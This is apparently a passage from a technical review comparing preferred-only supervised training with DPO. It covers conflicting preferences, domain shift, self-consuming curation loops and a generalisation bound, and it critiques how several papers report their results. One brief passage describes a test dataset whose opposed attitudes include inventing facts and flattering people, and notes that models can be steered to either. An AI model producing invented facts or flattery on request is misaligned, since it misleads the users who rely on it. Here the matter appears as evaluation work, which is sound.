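| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8% | 27.0% | 25.4% | 25.8% |

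Preferred-only training beat DPO on every model, and adding DPO afterwards never helped. Preferred-only training also did better on security, raising the share of secure answers to between 84% and 90%, depending on the model, compared with 72% to 81% for DPO.

Yin and colleagues had predicted this for tasks with a verifiable best answer. DPO can move probability to responses outside the training pairs, which is wasteful if the preferred response is already correct. They expected this to help on tasks such as writing efficient code, where a program faster than the preferred one may exist.

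The evidence for that second prediction is weak. Adding DPO increased the number of problems with a correct and efficient solution for four of the six models, but by at most two problems out of 500. For Magicoder, it reduced the number by 13. When the goal was simpler code, preferred-only training alone did better on five of the six models. Adding DPO usually raised the share of efficient programs among those that passed all the tests, so it may have strengthened the preference for efficiency while making correct programs somewhat less common.

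The preferred solutions came from human programmers and from models with 32 to 34 billion parameters, so the small models could improve a lot by copying them. Geng and colleagues found the opposite outcome when they tested weak preferred responses. Neither result shows that one method is better in general.

### The choice of paired method

Most of these comparisons use DPO to represent paired training, and a different paired loss might change the result. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) compared eight such losses, including DPO, IPO and ORPO, using the same training procedure. Their main experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and they tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each method.

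After this tuning, the other methods performed about as well as DPO or worse. The choice of score, such as a ratio to the reference model or an odds ratio, made little difference. Performance depended more on whether the loss compared the two responses directly or raised one response's score and lowered the other's independently, and direct comparison generally worked better. ORPO, which normally combines imitation and comparison in one stage, improved when the researchers added a separate supervised stage before it and a β setting.

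Small differences between methods call for caution in any experiment that tries only one setting per method, because one loss may appear better only because the learning rate happens to suit it.

### Training on both sides of a contradiction

Unlike the experiments described so far, *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) focuses on conflicting preferences. It uses a new dataset, Value Conflict Dilemma, which contains 4,652 scenarios about everyday and professional decisions. Each scenario has two to five options, and each option reflects one of two opposed attitudes, such as taking or avoiding risk, competing or collaborating, or wanting a reward now or later. A scenario might ask whether to leave a secure job for a start-up.

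GPT-4o wrote the scenarios and labelled the options. Human annotators checked 200 scenarios and agreed with more than 98% of the labels. The conflict is still synthetic, because nobody recorded which option real people would choose.

The researchers' method, Preference-Paired Fine-Tuning (PFT), trains on both sides of each scenario. Let $p^+$ and $p^-$ be descriptions of the two attitudes, and let $y^+$ and $y^-$ be answers that fit them. The loss is

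$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PFT}} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\lambda_+ \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x, p^+) - \lambda_- \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x, p^-)\big]$$

where the weights $\lambda_+$ and $\lambda_-$ are normally both 1. Despite its name, PFT isn't paired training in the sense used here, because it doesn't treat either answer as rejected. It is supervised training on two target answers, each with its own instruction.

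At test time, the model needs information about which side the user wants. In the main experiments, the prompt describes the user's attitude. Wang and colleagues also tried giving the model three examples of a user's earlier choices and having it infer the attitude from them to guide its next answer.

The table shows how often each model picked an option that fitted the requested attitude, averaged over both sides.

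| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 66.0% | 51.9% |
| Supervised, first side only | 60.3% | 64.5% | 79.3% |
| Supervised, second side only | 59.7% | 57.4% | 77.5% |
| DPO, first side only | 60.1% | 67.5% | 78.5% |
| DPO, second side only | 53.6% | 56.5% | 84.4% |
| Supervised, both sides | 79.6% | 59.8% | 86.6% |
| DPO, both sides | 75.9% | 73.3% | 87.0% |
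| PFT | 85.1% | 75.0% | 88.9% |

Training on only one side can teach a model to ignore instructions about which side to favour. After supervised training on the first side, Qwen2.5-3B gave a fitting answer 85% of the time when prompted for that side, but only 35% of the time when prompted for the other, down from 64% before training. Including both sides in the training data largely fixed this for both supervised training and DPO.

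PFT had the highest average for all three models, but this doesn't show that supervised training handles conflict better than DPO. When the data included both sides, DPO beat ordinary supervised training on two of the three models in the table, and on two of three in a second dataset of behavioural questions (63% against 52% for Qwen2.5-3B and 71% against 68% for Qwen2.5-7B).

DPO sometimes beat PFT. On Value Conflict Dilemma with Qwen2.5-7B, two-sided DPO scored 74.4% on the second side, while PFT scored 72.4%. In the behavioural dataset, an automated judge gave Llama's free-text answers for the first side 8.93 out of 10 after two-sided DPO and 8.69 after PFT. With Qwen2.5-7B, one-sided DPO scored 84.0% on the side it was trained on, slightly above PFT's 83.3%, but only 42.0% on the other side.

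PFT's large lead over ordinary two-sided supervised training, 15 points on Qwen2.5-7B, is hard to explain. With equal weights, its loss is the supervised loss on the combined examples, so both should have the same optimum. PFT differs in putting the two sides of a scenario into the same update. If the order of the examples or some other training detail can matter that much, smaller differences between PFT and DPO are weak evidence about the methods themselves. The researchers also used the same learning rate for supervised training and DPO, but made three passes over the data for one and ten for the other.

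The paper's abstract reports a "44.76% improvement" in matching individual users from a short history. In the results, 44.76% is PFT's average accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B on a harder task, where the model must select every option that fits. The figure doesn't appear to measure an improvement.

The behavioural dataset is also an odd test of human values. Its pairs of opposed attitudes include inventing facts versus being accurate, and flattering people versus being truthful. Testing whether a model can follow either instruction is a useful way to measure control, but few users would ask for invented facts.

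A more basic limit of these experiments is that the prompt states the requested attitude, so the two target answers don't contradict each other. One is correct for a cautious user and the other for a bold one. In ordinary preference data, the prompt contains no such description, and the model has to divide its probability between answers that different people want. The experiments show that both kinds of training can keep two opposed behaviours available when something signals which is wanted, but they don't show what either method does without that signal.

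### Moving to unfamiliar prompts

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested how well different training methods carry over to a new kind of prompt. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with supervised fine-tuning and five preference methods: DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. The last two are forms of reinforcement learning. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is the usual algorithm for RLHF, and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) scores each response relative to others the model generates for the same prompt.

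The experiments included three changes of domain. Models trained on summaries of Reddit posts had to summarise news articles, models trained on engineering questions had to answer cooking questions, and models trained to handle requests about cybercrime safely had to handle requests about violence. For summaries and answers, GPT-5-nano compared the model's output with a human-written reference. On a sample of the questions, GPT-5-nano's judgements agreed with people's 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

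Summarisation gave the clearest differences. These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Reddit posts | News articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 16.0% | 29.0 |
| Supervised, on Reddit | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Supervised then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Supervised then GRPO, on Reddit | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Supervised then PPO, on Reddit | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |
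| Supervised, on a teacher's news summaries | 95.7% | 83.4% | 12.3 |
| Supervised then DPO, on a teacher's news summaries | 95.8% | 78.5% | 17.3 |

The gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar prompts can be a misleading measure of over-specialisation. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO and similar methods as over-specialising because they had some of the largest gaps. DPO's gap was larger than that of supervised training, but its news summaries were much better, and about as good as those from GRPO and PPO. Its gap was large mainly because it improved so much on Reddit posts. PPO's gap was negative because it did worse on Reddit posts than the supervised model it started from.

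OLMo-3-7B behaved differently. The gap between DPO's win rates on Reddit and news was about one point when all the training data came from Reddit, but 20.9 points when the supervised stage also included news summaries (87.8% on Reddit and 66.9% on news). The loss alone therefore doesn't determine whether the gap is large.

The last two rows of the table come from pseudo-labelling. A larger "teacher" model summarised the news articles, and the researchers treated each summary as preferred to the human-written reference without comparing the two. Here supervised training is exactly preferred-only training, and it beat DPO on news articles by almost five points. When the teacher summarised Reddit posts instead, DPO transferred better, winning 62.9% of comparisons on news against 44.2% for preferred-only training. In this setting, rejected responses helped most when the model had no good examples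 from the new domain to imitate. The DPO models also had an extra stage of training, so the comparison isn't perfectly equal.

Pseudo-labelling worked about as well with a tenth of the teacher's summaries as with all of them, but it made the model's summaries more alike. The researchers generated 16 summaries of each text and measured how much they differed in meaning, scoring identical summaries 0 and more varied ones higher. The score was 0.46 after supervised training on Reddit data and 0.24 after DPO on the same data. With pseudo-labels it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for DPO, KTO and ORPO, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO.

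About 10% of the pseudo-labelled summaries started with "The article discusses" and moved on to what "the author argues". The teacher used this template at a similar rate, but only about 0.2% of the human references did. The judge evaluates each summary separately and doesn't penalise the repetition. Some loss of variety is harmless in a factual summary, but it would matter for prompts where people want different answers.

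Changing from engineering to cooking questions had little effect. On cooking questions, Llama won 60.1% of the time after supervised training on engineering answers and 61.5% after supervised training plus DPO. This was partly because the judge did not penalise answers that treated cooking as an engineering problem. Both scores were three to four points lower with a second judge that was instructed to penalise such answers.

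With OLMo, DPO undid some of the safety gains from supervised training. After supervised training on the teacher's safe answers, 95.6% of the model's responses about violence passed an automated safety check. After DPO on the teacher's pairs, only 63.1% did. KTO and ORPO didn't have this effect, and neither did DPO with Llama.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) tested how well DPO recognises preferred responses, rather than how well it writes them. They used the reward margin from DPO to predict which response in an unseen pair people or an automated labeller had preferred, and compared its accuracy with that of a separate reward model. On pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equally accurate. On pairs from other datasets, the separate model did better in more than 90% of comparisons, and DPO was less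 accurate by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

That weakness can affect later training. Lin and colleagues used each scorer to label new responses for two further rounds of DPO. The model trained on the separate reward model's labels reached 13.9% on AlpacaEval, and the model trained on the other scorer's labels reached 11.1%. They didn't test preferred-only training, so the result doesn't show which kind of training transfers better.

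### Which studies contain human disagreement

The source of the labels determines whether an experiment can show anything about conflict between people.

| Study | Who or what chose the preferred response | Human conflict in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, summaries and dialogue | People | Probably, but not measured |
| Zhang and Ranganath | A judge model that had learned from people's preferences | Only as far as the judge reproduces it |
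| Pan and colleagues | A reward model | No |
| Yin and colleagues | Tests and code-analysis tools | No |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o, for opposed instructions | Synthetic |
| Karouzos and colleagues, Reddit data | People | Probably, but not measured |
| Karouzos and colleagues, pseudo-labels | Nobody; the teacher's response always won | No |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | GPT-4 for general chat, people for summaries | Only in the summaries |
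| Lin and colleagues | People or AI labellers, depending on the dataset | In some datasets, but not measured |

Even the experiments with human labels report a single score for everyone. They don't separate the pairs on which people disagreed, or measure how satisfied the minority was with the trained model. Yao and colleagues came closer by using national opinion surveys to compare the model's answers with a real distribution of views, although the pairs were artificial.

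### Equal accuracy with different output

When preferences don't conflict, the two kinds of training can produce nearly the same results. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Accuracy was 89.9% after supervised training, 89.5% after DPO and 90.1% after one followed by the other. Each figure comes from a single run. The task has only two possible answers, one of them correct, so naming the rejected answer adds no information.

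The result changes when people disagree. In the earlier example, answers A and B are equally likely and 60% of people prefer A. Suppose every training pair compares A with B and is labelled by a random person. A is then the preferred response in 60% of pairs, so preferred-only training ends at 60% A and 40% B. The earlier figure was 55% because the responses were sampled independently, so some pairs contained the same answer twice. DPO with β = 0.1 ends at about 98% A, as before.

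| Measure | Preferred-only | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 60.0% | 98.3% |
| Probability of B | 40.0% | 1.7% |
| Margin accuracy on new labels | 60% | 60% |
| Win rate, everyone | 51.0% | 54.8% |
| Win rate, people who prefer A | 55.0% | 74.1% |
| Win rate, people who prefer B | 45.0% | 25.9% |

Margin accuracy is the same for both methods because both have made A more likely relative to B. The margin is therefore positive when the new label favours A, which happens 60% of the time, and negative otherwise. Accuracy depends only on which answer gained more, so it is the same whether the model shifts slightly towards A or B's probability falls almost to zero.

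The overall win rate differs by less than four points. To see the difference, a developer would have to sample many responses to the same prompt and count how often B appears, or measure the win rate separately for people who prefer each answer.

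## Repeated training on selected responses

One round of training on only the preferred response from each pair can at most double a response's probability, but developers can repeat the process by sampling new candidates from the trained model, asking people to choose again, and training on the new choices. Much the same happens unintentionally when the images that Midjourney users pick end up in later models' training data.

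In each round, the current model $p_t$ generates $K$ candidates, a person selects one, and the next model $p_{t+1}$ learns to imitate the selections. If training reaches its optimum,

$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\,H_t(y)$$

where $H_t(y)$ is $K$ times the chance that $y$ wins against $K-1$ random samples from the current model. This is the single-round target again, except that the competition changes as the model does.

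### One shared preference

Suppose everyone chooses according to the same Bradley–Terry scores $r$. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the loop then moves all the probability onto the highest-scoring responses the first model could produce. The average of $e^{r}$ rises in every round by at least

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_{\max}}}$$

so the model keeps changing for as long as it produces responses with different scores. In the end it gives only the responses that tie for the top score, in their original proportions. Any difference in score, however small, eventually eliminates the lower-scoring response.

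With very many candidates, $t$ rounds give the RLHF optimum for the same scores with $\beta = 1/t$. One round therefore gives the same model as RLHF with $\beta = 1$, and ten rounds give the same model as RLHF with $\beta = 0.1$, even though the loop never trains on a rejected response.

Ferbach and colleagues tested this on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. When selection favoured images that a classifier considered likely to be airplanes, the generator was producing almost nothing else within ten rounds. In another run, selection favoured images the classifier was confident about, whatever they showed. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

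Mixing in real data counteracts the collapse. If a share $\alpha$ of each round's training data comes from a fixed reference distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(y) = \alpha\,p_{\text{ref}}(y) + (1-\alpha)\,p_t(y)\,H_t(y)$$

For example, suppose everyone prefers A to B and chooses from two candidates. Without real data, A's share approaches 100%. If half the training data is real, and that half is split evenly between A and B, A's share levels off at about 71%. Ferbach and colleagues proved that training on such a mixture still raises the average $e^{r}$ above the starting model's, and that the model stays within a fixed KL divergence of the reference if $\alpha$ is above $(K-1)/K$. In their image experiment, training on two-thirds real data kept the classes roughly balanced while the average score rose.

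### Two groups with different favourites

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, asked what the loop does when people want different things. In their model, the person making each selection comes from group 1 with probability $q$ and from group 2 otherwise, and each group has its own scores, $r_1$ and $r_2$. With very many candidates, the update is

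$$p_{t+1}(y) = p_t(y)\left[q\,\frac{e^{r_1(y)}}{Z_1} + (1-q)\,\frac{e^{r_2(y)}}{Z_2}\right]$$

where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are the current model's averages of $e^{r_1}$ and $e^{r_2}$. These averages protect the smaller group. When its favourites become rare, its average falls, so each favourite that remains gets a larger boost. In practical terms, a member of the group can nearly always find something they like in a very large set, so the group keeps supplying its share of the training data.

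The result needs several assumptions besides the many candidates. The two groups' near-best responses must not overlap, and the first model must produce some of each. Every other response must lose probability in every round. Finally, neither group may like the other's favourites much. Falahati and colleagues measure this cross-appeal with leakage factors $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$. The first limits how strongly group 1's choices can boost group 2's favourites relative to its own, and the second does the same for group 2. If the share of group 1's favourites settles at a value $a$ between 0 and 1, then

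$$\frac{q-\kappa_1}{1-\kappa_1} \;\le\; a \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-\kappa_2}$$

With $q = 0.6$ and both factors at 0.1, the model ends up producing group 1's favourites between 56% and 67% of the time. As the factors approach zero, the share approaches 60%. A related result shows that the model will not end up producing only one group's favourites if $q$ lies between $\kappa_1$ and $1-\kappa_2$.

Falahati and colleagues interpret the 60:40 mixture as a fair compromise, using the Nash bargaining solution from game theory. This solution picks the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what each would get without a deal. Here each group's fallback is a model that produces only the other group's favourites. If the model produces group 1's favourites a share $a$ of the time, group 1's gain is proportional to $a$ and group 2's to $1-a$. Weighting the groups by size, the product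 is proportional to

$$a^{q}(1-a)^{1-q}$$

which is largest at $a = q$.

The fairness claim is limited in two ways. The solution is $q$ however much each group gains, so, like a vote, it doesn't reflect strength of feeling. The claim also covers only mixtures of the two groups' favourites, when a third response might suit both groups better. Suppose each group gives its own favourite a score of 5, the other group's favourite 0 and a compromise response 4. The 60:40 mixture gives the majority an average score of 3 and the minority 2, while a model that always gave the compromise would give everyone 4. Yet near the 60:40 mixture, the update multiplies the compromise's probability by about 0.73 in each round, so that probability shrinks towards zero. For it to grow, the compromise would have to beat each person's favourite more than a third of the time in a direct comparison, and with these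 scores it does so only 27% of the time.

### The experiments with conflicting preferences

In the simplest test, the model was a mixture of two-dimensional bell curves, and each preference favoured points near a different centre. The final mixture closely tracked $q$. When the two centres were less than about two units apart, the model merged them into a compromise. The setting suited the theory because the researchers used 100 candidates and, from the tenth round, fitted a model with exactly two clusters.

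The image experiment was less favourable to minorities. The two preferences were for different CIFAR-10 classes, and Falahati and colleagues measured the entropy of the generated classes after 25 rounds. Entropy is zero when every image belongs to one class.

| Smaller group's share of selections | Entropy of a two-class mixture in that proportion | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.01 |
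| 20% | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.10 |

With a 30% minority, an entropy of 0.04 means the minority's class had almost vanished. If only two classes remained, the rarer one made up less than 1% of the images. At 40% and 50%, the entropy is higher than two classes could produce, so some images of other classes must have survived. Falahati and colleagues describe the unequal cases as partial collapse towards the dominant preference. Their theory predicts a stable minority share when the groups' tastes are far enough apart, so the experiment supports it for nearly equal groups but not for smaller minorities.

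Two experiments used text. In one, a small GPT-2 model was trained for 20 rounds on selected responses, with half the selections favouring one response length and half another. The further apart the two target lengths were, the more varied the lengths remained. In the other, Qwen-2.5-1.5B was trained for 30 rounds on responses selected by a helpfulness model, a safety model or an even mixture of the two. Selecting for one quality damaged the other, while the mixture kept both at competitive levels. The mixture also kept the wording more varied, with about 0.60 of two-word sequences being distinct, against 0.47 to 0.49 with a single criterion. This is useful evidence for alternating between criteria, but a response can be both helpful and safe, so the experiment doesn't test groups whose favourites exclude each other.

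### Two, three or many candidates

Falahati and colleagues also varied the number of candidates from 16 to 1,024 and found that the results barely changed from 256 upwards. Preference data usually compares only two responses, far below that range. The paper's exact update rule also applies to small sets, so we can use it to work out a simple case with few candidates.

Suppose a model can give only two responses, A and B, and currently gives A with probability $p$. Sixty per cent of people always choose A if they see it, and 40% always choose B if they see it. Someone from the majority selects A unless all $K$ candidates are B. Someone from the minority selects A only if all $K$ candidates are A. A's probability after the next round is therefore

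$$p' = 0.6\,\big[1-(1-p)^K\big] + 0.4\,p^K$$

With two candidates, this gives

$$p' - p = 0.2\,p\,(1-p)$$

The change is positive whenever the model still gives both responses, so A's share rises towards 100%. From an even start, it reaches 89% after ten rounds and 98.7% after twenty. With three candidates,

$$p' - p = p\,(1-p)\,(0.8-p)$$

so A gains below 80%, loses above it and settles there. For larger sets, the resting point is the value of $p$ at which

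$$0.6\,\big[1 + (1-p) + \dots + (1-p)^{K-2}\big] = 0.4\,\big[1 + p + \dots + p^{K-2}\big]$$

| Candidates per round | A in the long run | B in the long run | Minority survives if larger than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 67.8% | 32.2% | 25% |
| 5 | 63.9% | 36.1% | 20% |
| 8 | 60.7% | 39.3% | 12.5% |
| 16 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 6.3% |

The last column follows from the case where B is very rare. A set of $K$ candidates is then $K$ times as likely to contain B as a single sample. Only the minority selects B from such a set, so B's share changes by a factor of $K$ times the minority's fraction of the population. B's share therefore grows only if the minority is larger than $1/K$ of the population. This is impossible with two candidates, and with Midjourney's four images it requires a minority of more than a quarter of users.

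Larger sets help because they can contain the two responses in unequal numbers, and the scarcer response then gets a larger share of the selections than of the candidates. In a set with two copies of A and one of B, B makes up a third of the candidates but gets 40% of the selections. In a set with one A and two Bs, A makes up a third and gets 60%. A mixed pair always contains one of each, so a rare response never gets this advantage, and the majority's 60% compounds in every round.

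Sets of three also distinguish conflicting preferences from inconsistent choices. If everyone prefers A but picks it from a mixed pair only 60% of the time, pairs give the same data and the same training result as when 60% of people always choose A and the rest always choose B. With those conflicting groups, people also select A 60% of the time from a set of three containing both responses. If everyone prefers A and their inconsistent choices follow the Bradley–Terry model extended to three options, they select A 75% of the time from a set with two As and one B, and 43% of the time from a set with one A and two Bs. Under this shared preference, repeated training takes A's share to 100%, however many candidates people see.

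Real people fall between these extremes, with lasting tastes that they follow imperfectly. Suppose each person's Bradley–Terry score for their favourite is higher than their score for the other response by $d$, and let $\kappa = e^{-d}$. With very many candidates, the majority's favourite settles at

$$\frac{0.6 - 0.4\,\kappa}{1-\kappa}$$

or at 100% if the formula gives more than that. If people choose their own favourite from a pair 88% of the time ($d = 2$), A settles at 63%. If they do so 73% of the time ($d = 1$), it settles at 72%. At 60% or below, A takes over completely. The minority therefore survives only if people follow their own tastes more reliably than the majority's share of the population. Weakly held preferences could explain the lost minorities in the image experiment, although imperfect training could too.

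All these figures assume exact training on unlimited selections. In a real loop with a few hundred selections per round, a rare response could disappear by chance, and the model couldn't recover it from its own outputs.

### Variable and changing preferences

Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, model disagreement differently. They add a separate random amount to each candidate's score, as if a different person had scored each one. Without real data, this kind of variation doesn't preserve diversity. It averages into a single score for each response,

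$$Q(y) = e^{r(y)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\varepsilon(y)}\big]$$

where $\varepsilon(y)$ is the random part, and the loop moves all the probability onto the responses with the highest $Q$. Groups survive in Falahati and colleagues' model because one person with one set of tastes judges all the candidates in a set.

Averaging $e^{\varepsilon}$ can also favour divisive responses. Suppose everyone scores one response at 1, while half the population scores another at 3 and the other half scores it at −3. The second response has a lower average score (0 rather than 1), but its $Q$ is about 10, compared with 2.7 for the first. With very many candidates, the loop would keep only the divisive response.

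Zhao, Fu and Pham also show how fragile the loop is without real data. If two responses score 1.00 and 0.99, the first ends up with all the probability, but raising the second score by 0.02 reverses the outcome completely. They proved that when the share of real data $\alpha$ is above $(K-1)/K$, the loop instead converges to a single distribution from any starting point. Errors of up to $\eta$ in the scores can then move at most

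$$\frac{\eta\,\rho}{4(1-\rho)}, \qquad \rho = K(1-\alpha)$$

of the probability. With four candidates and 90% real data, errors of up to 0.3 move no more than 5%.

In the 60:40 example with two candidates, the theorem requires more than 50% real data, but much less may be enough. If 10% of the training data comes from an even mixture of A and B, A settles at 79% instead of 100%, about the same as adding a third candidate. Zhao, Fu and Pham leave open whether the loop always converges when the share of real data is below their threshold.

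So far, people's tastes have stayed fixed while the model changed. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let exposure change them. They describe each response by a list of features and people's collective taste by a matching list of weights, $w_t$. After each round, the weights move towards the average features of the new model's outputs, $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$:

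$$w_{t+1} = (1-c)\,w_t + c\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

The rate $c$ sets how quickly people come to like what they see. Without real data, any response with distinctive features can come to dominate if the model and people's tastes both start close enough to it. The outcome can then depend on an early advantage, even if people would have been just as happy with a different response.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the simulated users initially preferred only airplanes, and airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred only cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 90% real data, both runs stayed close to an even mix of classes. These runs provide little evidence about changing tastes because $c$ was only 0.01. Over 20 rounds, the preference weights could move at most 18% of the way towards the model's outputs, so a fixed preference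 would have produced nearly the same collapse.

Wei and colleagues also proved that enough real data leads to one stable outcome, but their condition is very strict. At the experiment's settings, it would allow about one selected image for every ten billion real ones, but the experiment was stable with one in ten. The choice of real data matters as well as the amount. The team designed a reference set weighted towards four classes they wanted to protect, each with a target of at least 8% of the output. When this set supplied a third of the data, all four classes were above 8% after 20 rounds. An evenly balanced set missed the target for all four even when it supplied half the data.

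Wei and colleagues' main model has one collective taste, so it doesn't show how exposure affects a minority. The 60:40 example suggests that exposure could remove the protection that larger candidate sets provide. With three candidates, the majority's favourite settles at 80% of the output, although the majority is only 60% of the population. If people gradually come to prefer what they see most, the majority grows. Once it reaches two-thirds of the population, its favourite eventually makes up all of the output. With 16 candidates, the output almost matches the population, so this drift would be very slow.

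Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two models that train on each other's outputs in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*. They found that adding more human-selected data to one model's training can make that model match its own users' preferences less well.

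## Transfer to new prompts when people hold different values

The formulas for preferred-only training and DPO describe what a model learns about one prompt from many labels. Real datasets often have one label per prompt, and users send prompts that no annotator has seen, so the outcome also depends on how training on one prompt changes the model's behaviour on another. In *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, Im and Li (2025) worked this out for DPO on a dataset covering many values, to find how many examples of each value a developer needs as the number of values grows. The paper is separate from their work on noisy labels, and an earlier version appeared as *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (2024).

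### Values as pairs of clusters

The running example is Anthropic's persona dataset. Each persona, such as "risk-averse", has 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say one of these statements. For the risk-averse persona, the preferred answer is "Yes" to a statement about playing it safe and "No" to one about enjoying large risks.

Before answering, a language model converts the prompt into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Im and Li assume that the embeddings of statements about value $k$ form two clusters:

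$$g(x) = \ell\, e \pm c_k + \text{random spread}$$

Here $e$ is a direction common to all prompts and $c_k$ is a direction specific to the value. Both have length one, and $\ell$ lies between ¼ and ½. The sign is plus for statements that express the value and minus for statements that express its opposite. The spread has standard deviation $v$ in every dimension. The directions for different values are at right angles, so a statement's position on risk does not predict its position on agreeableness. Each value has two clusters of $Q$ training examples, so $K$ values give $N = 2KQ$ examples in total.

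One consistently risk-averse person could supply every label in both clusters, so the clusters need not come from two groups of people who disagree.

### How one example changes the margin on another

To make the mathematics manageable, Im and Li assume that each response is a single token and that training changes only the model's last layer. That layer is a matrix $W$ that turns an embedding into a score for every token. The reward margin is then

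$$r = \beta\,(\mathbf y_w - \mathbf y_l)^\top (W - W_{\text{ref}})\, g(x)$$

where $\mathbf y$ is a list with a one in the position of the response's token and zeros elsewhere. Training on example $i$ adds a multiple of $(\mathbf y_{w,i} - \mathbf y_{l,i})\,g(x_i)^\top$ to $W$. Substituting this into the margin of a new pair, marked with a tilde, gives the speed at which that margin changes:

$$\tau\,\frac{d\tilde r}{dt} = \frac{\beta^2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(-r_i)\; m_i\; s_i$$

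The constant $\tau$ sets the pace of training, and $\sigma(-r_i)$ is the usual DPO weight. The similarity $s_i$ is the dot product of the two prompts' embeddings. The shared-response factor $m_i$ is the dot product of the two pairs' differences $\mathbf y_w - \mathbf y_l$. It is 2 if both pairs have the same preferred token and the same rejected token, −2 if those tokens are swapped, and 0 if the pairs have no token in common.

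Suppose the new prompt is a cautious statement whose preferred answer is "Yes". If we set $\ell = ½$ and ignore the random spread, training examples affect its margin as follows.

| Training example | Shared responses | Similarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious statement, "Yes" preferred | 2 | 1.25 | +2.5 |
| Reckless statement, "No" preferred | −2 | −0.75 | +1.5 |
| Statement about another value, "Yes" preferred | 2 | 0.25 | +0.5 |
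| Statement about another value, "No" preferred | −2 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Cautious statement, "No" preferred | −2 | 1.25 | −2.5 |

Examples that give opposite answers to opposite statements reinforce each other, because the two minus signs cancel. Examples of other values have small effects that roughly balance if "Yes" and "No" are equally common. Only the examples in the last row conflict, and Im and Li's setup contains none of these.

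### Stopping early and the error bound

Many theories of generalisation describe models trained until they fit their data almost perfectly. Developers usually train a language model on preferences for only a few passes, so Im and Li stop the clock at

$$t = \frac{K\,\tau\ln 3}{5\beta^2}$$

This time is proportional to the number of values, $K$, since each value supplies only $1/K$ of the average update. They prove that at this point every training margin is, with high probability, between about 0.027 and 1.1. In Bradley–Terry terms, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability between 50.7% and 75%. The lower bound is weak, since with $\beta = 0.1$ it means that the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's has risen by only 32% since training began.

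For new prompts about the same values, they bound the share of pairs whose margin is zero or negative:

$$\text{error} \le 2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

With ten values and 875 labelled examples per cluster (17,500 in total), the bound is about 5.5%. With fewer than about 730 examples per cluster, the bound is above 100% and therefore uninformative.

To keep the bound below some target $\delta$, take logarithms and rearrange:

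$$Q \ge 45\,\big[\ln K + 2\ln Q + \ln(2/\delta)\big]$$

The term $2\ln Q$ changes slowly, so the required $Q$ grows roughly in proportion to $\ln K$.

| Values | Examples per cluster for a 5% bound | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 764 | about 1,500 |
| 10 | 880 | about 17,600 |
| 100 | 995 | about 199,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,108 | about 2.2 million |

Im and Li conclude that the number of examples per value "must grow logarithmically" with the number of values. Their theorem shows that this many are enough under its assumptions, but not that fewer would fail. The factor $K$ enters because the proof adds up the chances that the new prompt is unusually close to, or far from, any one training prompt, and a different proof might not need it.

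A more serious problem with reading the formula as a rule for collecting data is that the proof's exponent depends on how tight the clusters are. Im and Li obtain $e^{-Q/45}$ by assuming that the spread $v$ is at most $1/(32\sqrt{Q})$, so a cluster with four times as many examples has to be twice as tight. Collecting more statements about risk doesn't make them more alike. If the spread stayed the same, the proof's bound would get worse with more data, because $Q^2$ would grow and the exponential would not shrink.

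The guarantee also holds only with a certain probability over the choice of training examples. If there are ten values and each shares an answer token with four others (the most the theorem allows), the proof's formula for that probability is negative until $Q$ reaches about 3,200.

### Tests on personas

Im and Li first checked whether real embeddings look like the clusters their theorem assumes. In Llama-3.1-8B, embeddings from different personas were very similar, but close to orthogonal after their shared component was subtracted. This supports the overall picture, but the numbers don't fit the theorem closely. The theorem's setup implies a cosine similarity of at most about 0.2 between prompts about different values (1 would mean the same direction), whereas Im and Li describe the measured similarity as high. When the embeddings had an average length of one, their average squared distance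 from their cluster's centre was 0.227, while the version of the theorem with $e^{-Q/45}$ allows about 0.005.

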